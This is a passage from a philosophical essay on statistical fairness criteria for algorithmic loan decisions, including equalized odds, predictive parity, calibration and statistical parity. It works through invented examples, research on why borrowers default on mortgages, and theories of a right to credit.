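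To reach predictive parity, the lender would have to give up equal error rates. If it kept approving 80% of repayers in both groups, it could cut its approvals of group B's defaulters from 20% to 5%, which would raise the repayment rate among group B's borrowers to 94%. Or it could raise its approvals of group A's defaulters from 20% to 80%, which would lower the repayment rate among group A's borrowers to 80%. It would then approve group A's repayers and defaulters at the same rate, so its predictions would no longer distinguish between them.

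The exception is a lender that approves no defaulters. All its borrowers repay, so it passes both tests even if it refuses some repayers. But if it approved 80% of repayers in each group and no defaulters, 44% of the people it refused in group A would have repaid, against 17% in group B. Only perfect prediction removes that gap as well.

The conflict can be large. In an invented example by Hellman, a medical test's positive results are correct about three quarters of the time for each of two groups, the Greens and the Blues. Because the disease is more common among the Greens, the test detects 91% of sick Greens but only 42% of sick Blues.

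Heidari and colleagues disagree with the many writers who have taken results like this to mean that some unfairness is inevitable. They say equalized odds assumes that people with the same outcome are equally accountable for it, and predictive parity assumes the same of people with the same prediction. In most settings at most one of these assumptions is acceptable, so nobody needs to satisfy both tests. If the nurse and the driver have equal claims because both would repay, it isn't unjust that group B's borrowers default more often.

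This removes the dilemma for anyone who thinks claims have a single basis, but not for someone who thinks that risk and outcome both count, as need and desert might both count in dividing a budget. *Predictive fairness* (Herlitz, 2022) offers rules for people who hold the second view. The first is that a method that does better on one dimension of fairness and worse on none is better overall. The second is that a method that is relatively better for a worse-off group is preferable to one that favors a better-off group. Applying the second rule to loans requires knowing whether a loan that ends in default was good for the borrower.

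### Coins in two rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) takes an obviously fair case and checks which statistical criteria of fairness it violates. Each person gets a random coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and goes to one of two rooms at random. A predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50% and tails if it is below. Hedden supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

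| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads on the labels | 12 people at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 people at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Of those, people with a heads prediction | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| People whose coins land tails but who had a heads prediction | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads predictions that come true | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

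If heads stands for repaying a loan, people who would repay have a 90% chance of approval in room A and a 60% chance in room B. The lender fails equalized odds even though both rooms have the same repayment rate. The lender ignores which room people are in, uses only the relevant fact about each person, and predicts as well as anyone could. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates alone cannot make a predictor unfair to people because of their group.

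The case is a problem for the three-step argument because either the first or the third step must be false. If landing heads qualifies a person, then equally qualified people in the two rooms have unequal chances and nobody has wronged them, so the third step is false. If the label qualifies a person, the first step is false. The second option seems more natural, because before the toss nothing distinguishes a person in room B whose 60% coin will land heads from one whose 60% coin will land tails.

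Predictive parity also fails in the coin example, where heads predictions come true 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B. It can fail merely because one group's approved applicants are further above the cutoff than the other's. Of the eleven statistical tests Hedden examined, only calibration cannot fail in this setup, so the test that fits the rival view is calibration together with a single cutoff.

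Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, also argues that fairness depends on the cutoff. He criticizes equality of false positive rates as a measure of fairness in cases like COMPAS, where a false positive is a person the program wrongly flags as dangerous. The equivalent in lending is an applicant who would repay but whom the lender refuses.

Suppose that 60 of group A's 100 applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and the other 40 have a 50% chance. In group B, 20 applicants have a 90% chance and 80 have a 50% chance. With a cutoff of 82%, the lender approves everyone at 90% and nobody at 50%. It approves 54 of group A's 74 repayers (73%) and 18 of group B's 58 (31%). The lender treats applicants with the same chance of repaying the same way in both groups, so the gap comes entirely from the mix of people in each group. On Long's view, a refused repayer in group B has no complaint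 that an equally risky person in group A doesn't also have.

Critics of equal error rates often object that the rates average over people far from the cutoff, whose decisions were never in doubt. This problem is called infra-marginality. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* (2025) lists it among several known problems with the measures, and adds that practitioners still rely on them to look for bias, through popular toolkits such as Microsoft's Fairlearn.

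Hedden acknowledges that the rooms in his case have no history of oppression and don't affect how anyone's coin lands, whereas race and sex have a long history of oppression and affect both people's behaviour and the information a lender has about them. He also allows that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness. A reply to Hedden, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accepts that fairness doesn't require equal error rates in every system. But it argues that the coin case doesn't apply to most automated decision systems now in use, and that equal error rates might be necessary for fairness in some of them.

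### What the lender doesn't know

In Hedden's example, each coin is labeled with its chance of landing heads. Loan applicants have no label giving their chance of repaying, and lenders know much more about some groups than others.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 have a 90% chance of repaying and 50 have a 50% chance. Group A's applicants have long credit records, so the lender can separate the safe ones from the risky ones. Group B's applicants are recent immigrants with no credit records in the country, so the lender can't tell them apart and gives them all a score of 70%. The scores are calibrated in both groups. With a single cutoff of 82%, the lender approves the 50 safe applicants in group A and nobody in group B. In each group, 70 applicants would repay, but the lender approves 45 of them in group A and none in group B.

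If claims to a loan depend on the lender's estimate of risk, group B has no obvious complaint, because the lender treats everyone with a score of 70% alike. That is hard to accept, because group B's safe applicants are exactly as safe as group A's, and the lender turns them away only because it doesn't know they are safe. Hedden doesn't have to call this lender fair, since he thinks calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness. But his coin case can't show what else a lender owes people, because the predictor in it already has all the relevant information.

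A defender of equalized odds can use the immigrant case to revise the test. Under the revised test, whether an applicant is qualified depends on her real chance of repaying on the day she applies, given her income, her habits and everything else about her, known to the lender or not. Qualified applicants must have the same chance of approval in every group. The coin predictor passes because it predicts heads for everyone whose coin favors heads, in both rooms. The lender with the immigrant applicants fails because it approves all of the safe applicants in one group and none in the other. Both results seem right.

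The revision gives up the original first step of the argument, so the nurse and the driver no longer have equal claims just because both would repay. It also makes the test harder to run, because a lender's records contain even less evidence of a person's real chance of repaying than of the outcome. How much the revision changes the test's results depends on how much of the future is already settled when a person applies. If her circumstances almost completely determine whether she will repay, her real chance is close to 0% or 100%, and the revised test gives nearly the same results as the original.

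Hellman defends error rates differently, arguing that a score's accuracy bears on what we should believe about a person, whereas fairness is usually about how we should act. A calibrated score may justify the belief that the driver has a 60% chance of repaying, but it doesn't follow that refusing him is fair. This is an effective objection to anyone who treats calibration as the whole of fairness. It is weaker against Long's claim that a lender should apply the same cutoff to people who present the same risk, because that claim is already about action.

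Hellman also asks for much less than equalized odds. Her measure is the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In lending, the false negative rate is the share of would-be repayers whom the lender refuses. A lender that errs on 10% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in group A, and on 40% of each in group B, fails equalized odds but has a ratio of 1 in both groups. She treats a difference in the ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness rather than as unfairness itself. In the coin case the ratios are 3 and 1, so an auditor would have reason to investigate, and she would stop after reading the labels.

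One of Hellman's concerns is that outcome data may be inaccurate. She cites *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21. The state pointed to arrests for drunk driving. Justice Brennan doubted the figures because the police might arrest reckless young men but escort reckless young women home. Loan records can mislead for the same reason. Hertweck and Heitz describe bank clerks who are more lenient about deadlines with men than with women. If a man and a woman paid equally late, the data could then record him as a repayer and her as a defaulter, and equalized odds would compare him with repayers and her with defaulters.

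Hinsch's *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026) is the most thorough recent criticism of equalized odds. He accepts that a lender must treat equal cases equally, which is close to the third step of the argument. He rejects the first step because he thinks two applicants are equal cases when they share the same predictive features. In his view, a model is procedurally fair when its predictions are equally reliable in every group, and this is the only formal requirement. In 2023 he had argued that rates like those in equalized odds were the right measure of fairness, which he now calls a mistake.

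He gives several reasons:

- Error rates describe people whose outcome we already know, and nobody needs a score for them.
- An estimate of a person's risk of misjudgment should use all the evidence, including the prediction itself. Error rates leave the prediction out.
- If both kinds of test were valid, companies could pick whichever suited them and still claim to meet the rules. He calls this fairness shopping.

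The first reason seems to me the weakest. A fact can matter to fairness even if nobody knew it when the decision was made. A court doesn't know which defendants are innocent, but we can still ask afterwards whether it convicted innocent people of one race more often. The better objection is that repayment, unlike innocence, isn't yet settled when the decision is made.

Hinsch considers an airline passenger who knows that he isn't carrying a bomb, and so judges his risk of being flagged by how often the scanner flags harmless people. The security staff don't know that he is harmless, so they estimate the risk differently. Hinsch denies that the staff must always act on the passenger's knowledge instead of their own. He adds that loans rarely raise this problem, because applicants don't know whether they will repay, and the bank may be the better judge. That seems right for someone who later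 loses her job, but it is less convincing for the immigrant with a steady income, who knows a good deal about herself that the lender doesn't.

### Repayment that never happens

A refused applicant has no repayment outcome on this loan. Suppose an auditor has only the lender's books. In group A, the lender made 68 loans, 64 of which were repaid, and refused 32 applicants. If none of the refused applicants would have repaid, the true positive rate is 64/64, or 100%. If all of them would have, it is 64/96, or 67%. In group B, with 50 loans, 40 repayments and 50 refusals, the rate could be anywhere from 44% to 100%. The auditor can't tell from the books whether the lender satisfies equalized odds exactly or misses it by a wide margin.

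Predictive parity has the advantage of needing only the records of people who got loans. Hinsch's standard lacks this advantage because he is concerned with people who suffer from a wrong adverse prediction, and in lending those are people who were refused. His measure would be the share of refused applicants who would have repaid, which is 50% in group A and 20% in group B, but a lender's records don't show that share either.

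Whether someone "would repay" also depends on the loan. Borrowing $10,000 over three years costs about $313 a month at 8% interest and about $398 at 25%. An applicant who can spare $350 a month would repay the first loan and default on the second. *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* (Beigang, 2022) describes the lender as predicting whether an applicant would default if it granted the loan. That is the right kind of question, but the answer depends on the interest rate and the length of the loan.

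A lender can exploit this or overlook it. Suppose that 80 of the 100 applicants in each group would repay at 8% interest. The lender offers 8% to group A and 25% to group B, and at 25% only 50 people in group B would repay. As in the original example, the base rates are 80% and 50%, and the lender passes equalized odds by approving 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group. But 30 of group B's defaulters would have repaid at 8%. If the lender approves them at the same 20% rate as its other defaulters, 6 of them get loans. Judged at 8%, group B then has 80 repayers and the lender approves 46 of them, or 57.5%, against 80% in group A. The higher rate has moved 30 people out of the class of repayers, whose claims the lender had to respect.

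An auditor can prevent this by defining repayment at the same terms for everyone. In the notation of causal inference, $Y^1$ is whether an applicant would repay if the lender granted a specified loan. A lender meets the counterfactual version of equalized odds when

$$P(D=1 \mid Y^1=y, A=a)$$

is the same in every group, for $y=1$ and for $y=0$. Coston, Mishler and colleagues developed tests of this kind in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2020), partly with records from child welfare, where an intervention can prevent the very outcome that a model predicts. They showed that adjusting a model to equalize the ordinary error rates can widen the gap in the counterfactual ones.

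The estimation relies on approved applicants who resemble refused ones. Take group B, and suppose its applicants have either strong or weak records.

| Group B | Strong record | Weak record |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 40 | 60 |
| Loans | 40 | 10 |
| Loans that borrowers repaid | 38 | 2 |
| Estimated would-be repayers | 38 | 12 |

One in five borrowers with weak records repaid, so the auditor assumes that the same share of all 60 applicants with weak records, or 12, would have repaid. The group then has about 50 would-be repayers. The lender approved 40 of them, so the true positive rate is 80%.

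With many characteristics instead of two types of record, the auditor needs two models. One, $\hat\mu(x)$, estimates the chance that an applicant with characteristics $x$ would repay, and the other, $\hat\pi(x)$, estimates the chance that the lender approved them. The estimated base rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left[\hat\mu(X_i)+\frac{D_i}{\hat\pi(X_i)}\bigl(Y_i-\hat\mu(X_i)\bigr)\right].$$

The first term predicts an outcome for everyone. The second corrects those predictions using the outcomes of people who got loans, giving more weight to borrowers of a kind the lender usually refuses. The estimate is sound if either model is right, so statisticians call it doubly robust. Coston and colleagues use estimators of this type, and Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021) combined them with the lottery adjustment of Hardt and colleagues to let a decision-maker equalize the counterfactual rates.

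Two conditions have to hold. First, the data must include whatever the lender acted on. If a loan officer chose the ten weak-record borrowers because they told her about new jobs, and the data don't include jobs, the 50 people she refused were probably worse risks than the ten. If only one in ten of the 50 would have repaid, the true positive rate is 40/45, or 89%. Second, the lender must have approved some applicants of every kind. A lender with a strict cutoff approves nobody below it, so it has no record of how those people repay. It could approve a few of them at random, which would cost money, or use their repayments on other debts, as Hardt and colleagues did.

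A claim can depend on something that never happens. Courts compensate injured people for wages they would have earned, and in the school example of Loi and colleagues, a child's claim to cash depends on whether she would drop out without it. Loans pose a harder problem, because it may be neither true nor false that a refused applicant would have repaid. This could be the case if she had a 60% chance of repaying and events after the refusal would have decided whether she did.

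The table puts ten would-be repayers among the 50 refused applicants with weak records in group B. That estimate is the same whether ten particular people would have repaid or each of the 50 had a one-in-five chance of repaying, but the moral argument depends on which is true. If ten particular people would have repaid, each of them has the same claim as the 40 repayers who got loans, even though nobody can identify them. If each of the 50 had a one-in-five chance, none of them is a would-be repayer, and the first assumption gives none of them a claim equal to that of someone who repaid.

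## The assumption that repayers and defaulters may be treated differently

Equalized odds allows a lender to approve 80% of would-be repayers and only 20% of would-be defaulters. Anyone who thinks this is fair has to explain why a person who would default has less of a claim to a loan. The explanation might be based on what defaulters deserve, the money other people lose when borrowers default, or the harm a bad loan does to the borrower. Depending on the explanation, a would-be defaulter might have a weaker claim than a repayer, no claim at all, or even a claim to be refused, and each of these favors a different test.

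### What defaulters deserve

On one view, people who repay their debts deserve credit, and people who don't repay have only themselves to blame when a lender turns them down. Heidari and colleagues rely on something like this view when they derive equalized odds, since they assume that what a person deserves depends on whether she repays, and that it reflects only things she can fairly be held responsible for.

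If default were always a free choice, would-be defaulters might well have no claim to a loan. If it were partly a choice, they might have a weaker claim. If it were mostly bad luck, this view would give a lender no reason to treat them differently from repayers. Economists have studied which of these cases is closest to the truth, mainly for mortgages.

### Why people default on mortgages

A homeowner is "underwater" when she owes more on her mortgage than her home is worth. She might stop paying for that reason even though she could afford to continue, which economists call strategic default. In a cash-flow default, an event such as a lost job, an illness or a divorce leaves her unable to keep up with the payments. In a double-trigger default, she loses her income and can't pay off the loan by selling because she is underwater, though neither cause alone would have led her to default.

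Mortgage records don't show life events such as job loss, so the causes of default are hard to tell apart. Ganong and Noel (2023), in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, linked the mortgage records of 3.2 million JPMorgan Chase borrowers to their bank accounts, which showed their incomes. Income is still an imperfect guide to life events, because it doesn't reveal a large medical bill and nobody knows how big a drop in income should count as one.

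Ganong and Noel's solution was a comparison group. A borrower whose home is worth more than her mortgage has nothing to gain from strategic default, since she would do better to sell and keep the difference. When one of these "above-water" borrowers misses three payments, Ganong and Noel assume that a life event is the cause. The drop in income among above-water defaulters therefore shows what a default caused by a life event looks like in the data. They estimate the share of underwater defaults that required a life event as

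$$\frac{T_{\text{underwater defaulters}} - T_{\text{all underwater borrowers}}}{T_{\text{above-water defaulters}} - T_{\text{all underwater borrowers}}},$$

where $T$ is a group's average change in income over the past year. Suppose that incomes fell by 20% among above-water defaulters and by 10% among underwater defaulters, and did not change among underwater borrowers as a whole. The share would be one half. In the real data, the incomes of underwater defaulters fell almost exactly as much as those of above-water defaulters, and the share came to 94%. Only 6% of underwater defaults were strategic.

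Ganong and Noel then estimated what share of underwater defaulters would have defaulted even if their homes had kept their value. They used differences between cities in how widely house prices swing, and found that being underwater raises the risk of default by 43%. If these borrowers had not been underwater, their risk would have been 1/1.43, or 70%, as high. So 70% of underwater defaults were cash-flow defaults, and 24% were double-trigger defaults.

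Earlier studies had estimated that between 30% and 70% of defaults were strategic. A common method was to count a default as strategic if the household seemed to have enough money to pay. When Ganong and Noel applied this rule to a national household survey, it classified 39% of underwater defaulters as strategic, but also 37% of above-water defaulters, who had no motive to default strategically.

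Low (2022), in *What Triggers Mortgage Default?*, reached a similar result using a survey, linked to administrative mortgage records, of about 1,400 Americans who had fallen at least 90 days behind, roughly between 2014 and 2018. Nearly all reported at least one event that had strained their finances. Only 42% said that their household income had fallen significantly, and about a third of defaults came from something other than lost income, such as an illness, a divorce or a higher mortgage payment. Low acknowledges that people who defaulted by choice may report misfortunes they never had.

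Choice seems to play a larger part in some countries. In *What drives mortgage default in Europe?*, Lindner and Riedl (2026) used household surveys from 18 countries and found that a shortage of cash or being underwater each raised the probability of default by 4 to 6 percentage points on its own, while the two together raised it by about 16 points. Being underwater mattered less in countries with strong debt enforcement, which suggests that some owners consider the consequences of defaulting.

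### Luck and responsibility

If nearly all defaults require a life event, it is hard to argue that would-be defaulters deserve less because they choose not to pay. But Ganong and Noel did not show that 94% of underwater defaulters were blameless. By a "life event" they mean anything that would make an above-water borrower default. That could include gambling away a salary, and it includes defaulting on purpose to qualify for easier terms. A study they cite found that this was the motive for one in ten defaults of a certain kind after one company began offering defaulters generous terms. The studies also cover only people who got mortgages. Credit card borrowers and refused applicants might default for other reasons.

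One could reply that borrowers knowingly accept the risk of a life event. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished "option luck", which comes from a gamble that a person chose to take, from "brute luck", which she could not avoid. On the simplest view of debt, all borrowing is option luck, and borrowers are responsible for whatever follows. Linarelli, in *Debt in Just Societies*, argues that this is too simple, because households with less wealth have a greater need for debt to get decent housing, schools and transport to work, and because people make well-documented mistakes when they decide to borrow.

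Even if a loan is a fair gamble, a defaulter made the same choice as a repayer who took the same gamble. That choice may justify making the defaulter bear the loss, but it doesn't mean she had a weaker claim to the loan when they both applied.

Keeping up the payments isn't always a sign of good character either. A standard economic model predicts that deeply underwater owners will walk away. To explain why they don't, Ganong and Noel had to add a very large penalty for defaulting, equivalent to losing a quarter of one's consumption, which could include a bad credit record or the loss of a home the owner is attached to. *Is There a Puzzle in Underwater Mortgage Default?* (Loewenstein, Willen and colleagues, 2025) finds that realistic rents and a mild penalty are enough to explain why these owners keep paying. An owner who walks away still needs somewhere to live, so she may keep paying because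 it is the better deal.

Suppose we nevertheless made responsibility the claim differentiator and gave everyone except strategic defaulters an equal claim. In the two-group example, if 6% of would-be defaulters were strategic, about 99 of group A's 100 applicants and 97 of group B's would have equal claims. The lender approves 69% of these people in group A and 51% in group B. It satisfies equalized odds exactly, but on this view of responsibility it treats group B about as badly as it does by the standard of statistical parity.

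### The people who bear the losses

A default costs other people money. Meyer, in *The Ethics of Consumer Credit*, argues that a bank's shareholders, bondholders and depositors have moral claims on its managers, and that failing banks can raise interest rates for other borrowers or freeze lending altogether. These are good reasons to refuse people who would default, but they don't show that those people have no claim. If Romeo needed his last 40 to feed his children, he might be right to pay Abram nothing, but Abram's claim to his 20 would be just as strong. Similarly, depositors' interests could outweigh a would-be defaulter's claim without weakening it.

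Those interests also depend very little on any single loan. Meyer explains in *The Right to Credit* that banks create the money they lend by crediting the borrower's account, rather than handing over another customer's savings. A default reduces the bank's own capital, and depositors are in danger only if many loans fail. The lender in the two-group example makes 104 loans that borrowers repay and 14 that they don't. At the earlier gain of $18 per repaid loan and loss of $82 per default, it earns $724. It could lend to eight more defaulters and still make a small profit, but a ninth would cause a loss.

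A lender's interests also depend on an applicant's risk rather than on whether the applicant will repay. As Meyer points out, a bank may refuse ten applicants even if it knows that six of them will repay. With the figures above, it would earn $108 on the six and lose $328 on the other four, so it refuses all ten if it can't tell which six they are. Default isn't always bad for the lender, either. According to Meyer, borrowers in arrears are the most profitable customers because they pay heavy surcharges, and a bank that sells its loans to investors passes on some of the losses.

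A different version of the argument does concern the applicant's own claim. A loan is an exchange in which the borrower gets money now and promises to repay it with interest. Someone who cannot keep that promise is in effect asking for a gift, and a bank doesn't owe her one, even if her inability to repay is not her fault. On this reading, people who would default have no claim to a loan, although they may have a claim to some other kind of help.

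### The right to credit

Meyer's position is close to this, but he bases it on an argument about private property. His example is Jacob, who could run a successful bakery in New York but has no money and no collateral. Plenty of people in the city have the money he needs, but private property law stops him from using it. The state enforces that law by coercion. On the theory of legitimacy that Meyer adopts, it may do so only if no citizen could reasonably reject the arrangement.

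Jacob can reasonably reject an arrangement if an alternative would ease his complaint without giving anyone else an equally serious one. Meyer argues that private property with a right to credit is such an alternative. Jacob gets the use of the money for a while, and owners give up nothing comparable, partly because banks don't lend out their deposits. A society based on private property should therefore recognize a right to credit.

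The right covers only creditworthy applicants because if people could borrow regardless of their finances, failing businesses could survive indefinitely on new loans, and the economy would lose the discipline that helps to justify private property. This limit doesn't mean that other applicants deserve less. Meyer contrasts Jacob with Marcus, another baker, who starts out with equally reasonable hopes but never attracts enough customers to break even. Which of them succeeds depends largely on events that neither controls. Private property excludes Marcus just as it does Jacob, so they have the same complaint when they apply, and Marcus's later failure doesn't weaken it.

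On Meyer's account, applicants whom a bank justifiably judges uncreditworthy have a claim on the state instead. The state should help them become creditworthy for important purposes, for example by giving every young adult some capital or by opening up jobs that let people save for a deposit. Meyer doesn't want banks to lower their standards, because more loans would fail and the financial system would become less stable. If the state doesn't help, these applicants' claim goes unmet, and on Meyer's account they still have no complaint against the bank.

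In *The Ethics of Consumer Credit*, Meyer draws out what the right means for a lender's mistakes.

| | Lender approves | Lender refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicant | Rightful inclusion | Wrongful exclusion |
| Uncreditworthy applicant | Wrongful inclusion | Rightful exclusion |

Every wrongful exclusion violates the applicant's right to credit, but wrongful inclusions infringe rights only when there are enough of them to threaten the bank or the credit system. Meyer estimates very roughly that 5–10% of American borrowers are wrongfully included. He thinks the wrongfully excluded make up between a few percent and a third of the people who want credit.

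Meyer's two papers differ on a point that matters for equalized odds. *The Ethics of Consumer Credit* treats applicants as creditworthy if they are willing and able to service the loan, so creditworthy applicants are largely the people who would repay. *The Right to Credit* says that a bank owes loans to the people it is justified in judging creditworthy, and that nobody is entitled to a flawless assessment.

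The taxi driver with a 60% chance of repaying would in fact repay, so a bank that refuses him violates his right according to *The Ethics of Consumer Credit*. According to *The Right to Credit*, if the bank assessed him properly, he has a claim on the state but not on the bank. So only *The Ethics of Consumer Credit* supports using repayment itself as the claim differentiator. *The Right to Credit* supports using a careful estimate of risk, and adds that banks must collectively make such estimates well. Meyer's example of bad practice is rejecting people for lacking a credit history when a closer look would show that they are creditworthy, as happened to the immigrants in group B.

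### Two errors without weights

Equalized odds gives its two requirements equal weight. Suppose two lenders both approve 80% of group A's repayers and 20% of its defaulters. In group B, Northbank approves 70% of repayers and 20% of defaulters, while Southbank approves 80% of repayers and 30% of defaulters. Both fail equalized odds by ten percentage points, Northbank on repayers and Southbank on defaulters.

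If group B has 50 repayers and 50 defaulters, Northbank refuses five more repayers than it would with matched rates, and Southbank makes five more bad loans. On Meyer's view, Northbank has violated the rights of five more people, while Southbank's five extra loans violate nobody's rights unless its losses have become dangerous.

Equalized odds also compares rates, whereas a theory of rights gives a reason to care about the number of violations. The original lender refuses 16 repayers in group A and 10 in group B, for 26 violations in total. Suppose it buys better data and now refuses only 4 in group A and 5 in group B, for a total of 9. Both groups are better off, but the lender now fails equalized odds because it refuses 5% of repayers in group A and 10% in group B. A defender of the test can fairly answer that a repayer in group B is now twice as likely to suffer a violation as one in group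 A, and that this calls for an explanation. It would still be odd to tell the lender to return to its old model.

### Protecting the borrower

A loan can also harm the person who gets it. Linarelli lists poverty, job loss, ill health, stress and marital trouble among the possible consequences of default. If a lender can see that a loan will end this way, perhaps the applicant has a claim to be refused, which is the opposite of a repayer's claim.

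But she asked for the loan. Adults take risks that others would advise against, and a bank needs some special responsibility for their welfare to justify overruling them for their own good. Linarelli notes that English and American law generally gives lenders no such responsibility. Meyer mentions that an obligation not to overlend could rest on businesses' general duty to avoid harming their customers, although he prefers to rely on the right to credit.

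A duty to refuse is most plausible when the lender knows something the applicant doesn't, for example that almost nobody with her income has kept up the payments on a loan of this size. It is much less plausible for Marcus, whose bakery looked as promising as Jacob's. A lender could not have protected Marcus by refusing him without also refusing Jacob. So this argument supports a claim to be refused only for people whose default is foreseeable, not for everyone who will default. How bad default is for the borrower, and whether a failed loan can still leave her better off, depends on the value of loans.

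### An equal chance of a loan that will fail

Equalized odds requires equal approval rates across groups for would-be defaulters as well as for repayers, whereas equality of opportunity requires them only for repayers. The strongest case for the extra requirement rests on the view that loans people cannot repay are harmful. If a lender approves 80% of repayers in both groups, but 20% of group A's defaulters and 80% of group B's, it satisfies equality of opportunity, yet group B's defaulters are four times as likely to receive a loan they cannot repay.

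| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to would-be repayers | 64 of 80 | 40 of 50 |
| Loans to would-be defaulters | 4 of 20 | 40 of 50 |
| Share of borrowers who default | 6% | 50% |

This lender satisfies equality of opportunity but violates equalized odds, because a would-be defaulter in group B is four times as likely to get a harmful loan as one in group A. The lender might be a company that earns its money from late fees and markets its loans heavily to group B. If would-be defaulters have a claim to protection, this disparity is a serious objection to the lender's practice.

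If a failed loan is instead a windfall, group A's defaulters are the ones with a complaint, as in Heidari and colleagues' account, but their complaint is weaker. Nobody is entitled to the windfall, so they can object only that other people got lucky or were favored by the lender. Anyone who adopts equalized odds because its requirement for defaulters seems to share out a benefit is relying on this weaker complaint.

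Treating the loans as harmful also creates a problem, however. When the lender approves 20% of defaulters in each group, 4 of group A's 100 applicants get a loan that will fail, and so do 10 of group B's. Group B as a whole bears two and a half times the burden, and equalized odds allows this because it compares defaulters only with other defaulters. If a lender owes these people a refusal, the right approval rate for them is zero, and approving 20% in each group only means wronging them at equal rates.

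If a loan has the same value in every group, and groups with equal claims should fare equally well, the choice of test follows from what would-be defaulters can claim:

| What a would-be defaulter has | Test that fits |
|---|---|
| The same claim as a repayer | Statistical parity, if a loan is worth as much to defaulters as to repayers |
| A weaker claim | Equalized odds, with a higher approval rate for repayers |
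| No claim | Equality of opportunity |
| A claim to refusal | Equalized odds, with as few loans to defaulters as possible |

Viewing a loan as an exchange favors equality of opportunity, as does Meyer's argument, because neither gives a would-be defaulter a claim on the bank. Protection is the best available reason for preferring equalized odds. The view that would-be defaulters have a weaker but genuine claim is the hardest to support, because the desert argument that might have supported it depends on defaulters being responsible for their defaults.

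### When injustice decides who can repay

Equalized odds takes the groups' base rates, 80% and 50% in the running example, as given. If group B's members are less able to repay because society has treated them unjustly, a lender that satisfies equalized odds may still be perpetuating that injustice.

Statistical parity avoids this because it has no claim differentiator. In 2016, the computer scientists Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian made a well-known argument about when to use it, based on two opposed views of the data. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that records such as credit histories reflect people's real abilities about equally well in every group, so a gap in the records is a real gap in ability. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups have essentially the same abilities, and a gap in the records comes from how those abilities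 were measured. Statistical parity makes sense on the second view, but on the first it would lead a lender to treat people with similar abilities differently.

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, noticed that "we're all equal" could mean that groups have equal abilities now, or only that they were born with equal potential. They call whatever turns equal potential into unequal abilities "life's bias", and distinguish it from measurement bias, which makes equal abilities look unequal in the records.

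In an example from the researcher Reuben Binns, women's records show fewer repaid loans than men's. If this is because clerks are more lenient with men, the records contain measurement bias. If women find it harder to repay because they are more often single parents, the difference is due to life's bias, and even perfectly accurate records would show women defaulting more often. Equalized odds would compare women who repay with men who repay, and women who default because they are raising children alone would count as having a different claim to a loan than people who repay.

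Women are no more responsible for the effects of unequal childcare than for a clerk's leniency towards men. If it is unfair to let the clerk's bias affect a loan decision, it seems equally unfair to let the effects of childcare do so. Hertweck and colleagues add that life's bias isn't always unjust. Some philosophers think it is not unjust for children to benefit from their parents reading them bedtime stories, even if this is more common in some cultures than in others. This suggests that a decision-maker should use statistical parity if, and only if, the groups have equal potential at birth and either the measurements are biased or life's bias is unjust.

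Hertweck and colleagues formulate this condition to test it and conclude that it is false. In their first counterexample, babies in two groups, green and orange, would be equally likely to have a severe congenital disease if they grew up in the same conditions. Because of discrimination, green mothers more often live near polluting factories, so more green babies develop the disease. A treatment during pregnancy cures it but causes recurrent migraines, and doctors can predict perfectly who needs it. The groups have equal potential and the injustice is plain, so the condition requires equal treatment rates. But equal rates would mean leaving some sick babies untreated or giving healthy ones migraines for nothing. Nobody has reason to want a different decision for themselves, so nobody has a claim against the unequal rates.

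The second counterexample does not depend on past injustice. After a flood, rescue drones save more lives in the crowded city, where most orange people live, than in the suburbs, where most green people live. Sending nearly all of them to the city leaves green people with very little chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues think this is unfair because everyone needs rescue equally, whatever the history behind where they live. They admit that this case is weaker than the medical one, and they would accept a compromise between equal chances of rescue and the number of lives saved.

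Much depends on whether a loan harms someone who will default, as the treatment harms a healthy baby. Statistical parity would require the lender to make 18 more loans in group B to match group A's 68. Only 10 of the people it refused there would repay, so at least 8 of the new loans would fail. If failed loans harm borrowers, those 8 people have a complaint against statistical parity much like that of a baby given needless migraines. If failed loans still leave borrowers better off, the medical case has no parallel here, and the main cost falls on the lender, which would lose at least $476 of its $724 profit on the earlier figures.

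If the two groups were born with equal potential, 80 people in group B would repay in a just society, and injustice has turned 30 of them into would-be defaulters. These 30 have the strongest complaint of anyone in the example. But an ordinary loan doesn't undo what made them unable to repay, and statistical parity doesn't direct the extra loans to them rather than to the 20 who would have defaulted anyway. Meyer's remedy of making people creditworthy first would serve them better. But a bank can't always leave this to the state. If its own past refusals helped to keep group B poor, it has an obligation to the people it refused, whatever the state does.

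The flood case suggests that loans people need equally might call for statistical parity even without past injustice. Linarelli similarly proposes that the more a kind of debt matters to people's basic prospects, the more its regulation should take account of equality. Home mortgages and student loans would then face stricter demands than corporate debt. But a mortgage, unlike a rescue, may leave the person worse off. Hertweck and colleagues recommend judging fairness tests by how decisions distribute benefits and harms, as well as by what caused the differences between groups.

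## The assumption that a loan is worth the same in every group

An applicant's claim to a loan is a claim to what the loan would do for her, but equalized odds measures just the share of people who get loans. As the earlier derivation showed, equal approval rates guarantee equal utility only if loans and refusals are worth the same in every group.

### Putting values on the example

Suppose that, to an applicant, a refusal is worth 0, a repaid loan +1, and a loan that ends in default −1. In group A, the two-group lender makes 64 loans that are repaid and 4 that end in default, so the average applicant gains (64 − 4)/100 = 0.60. In group B, 40 are repaid and 10 end in default, so the average gain is 0.30. If default is four times as bad, the averages fall to 0.48 and 0. Group B's average is 0 because the ten people who default lose as much as the forty who repay gain.

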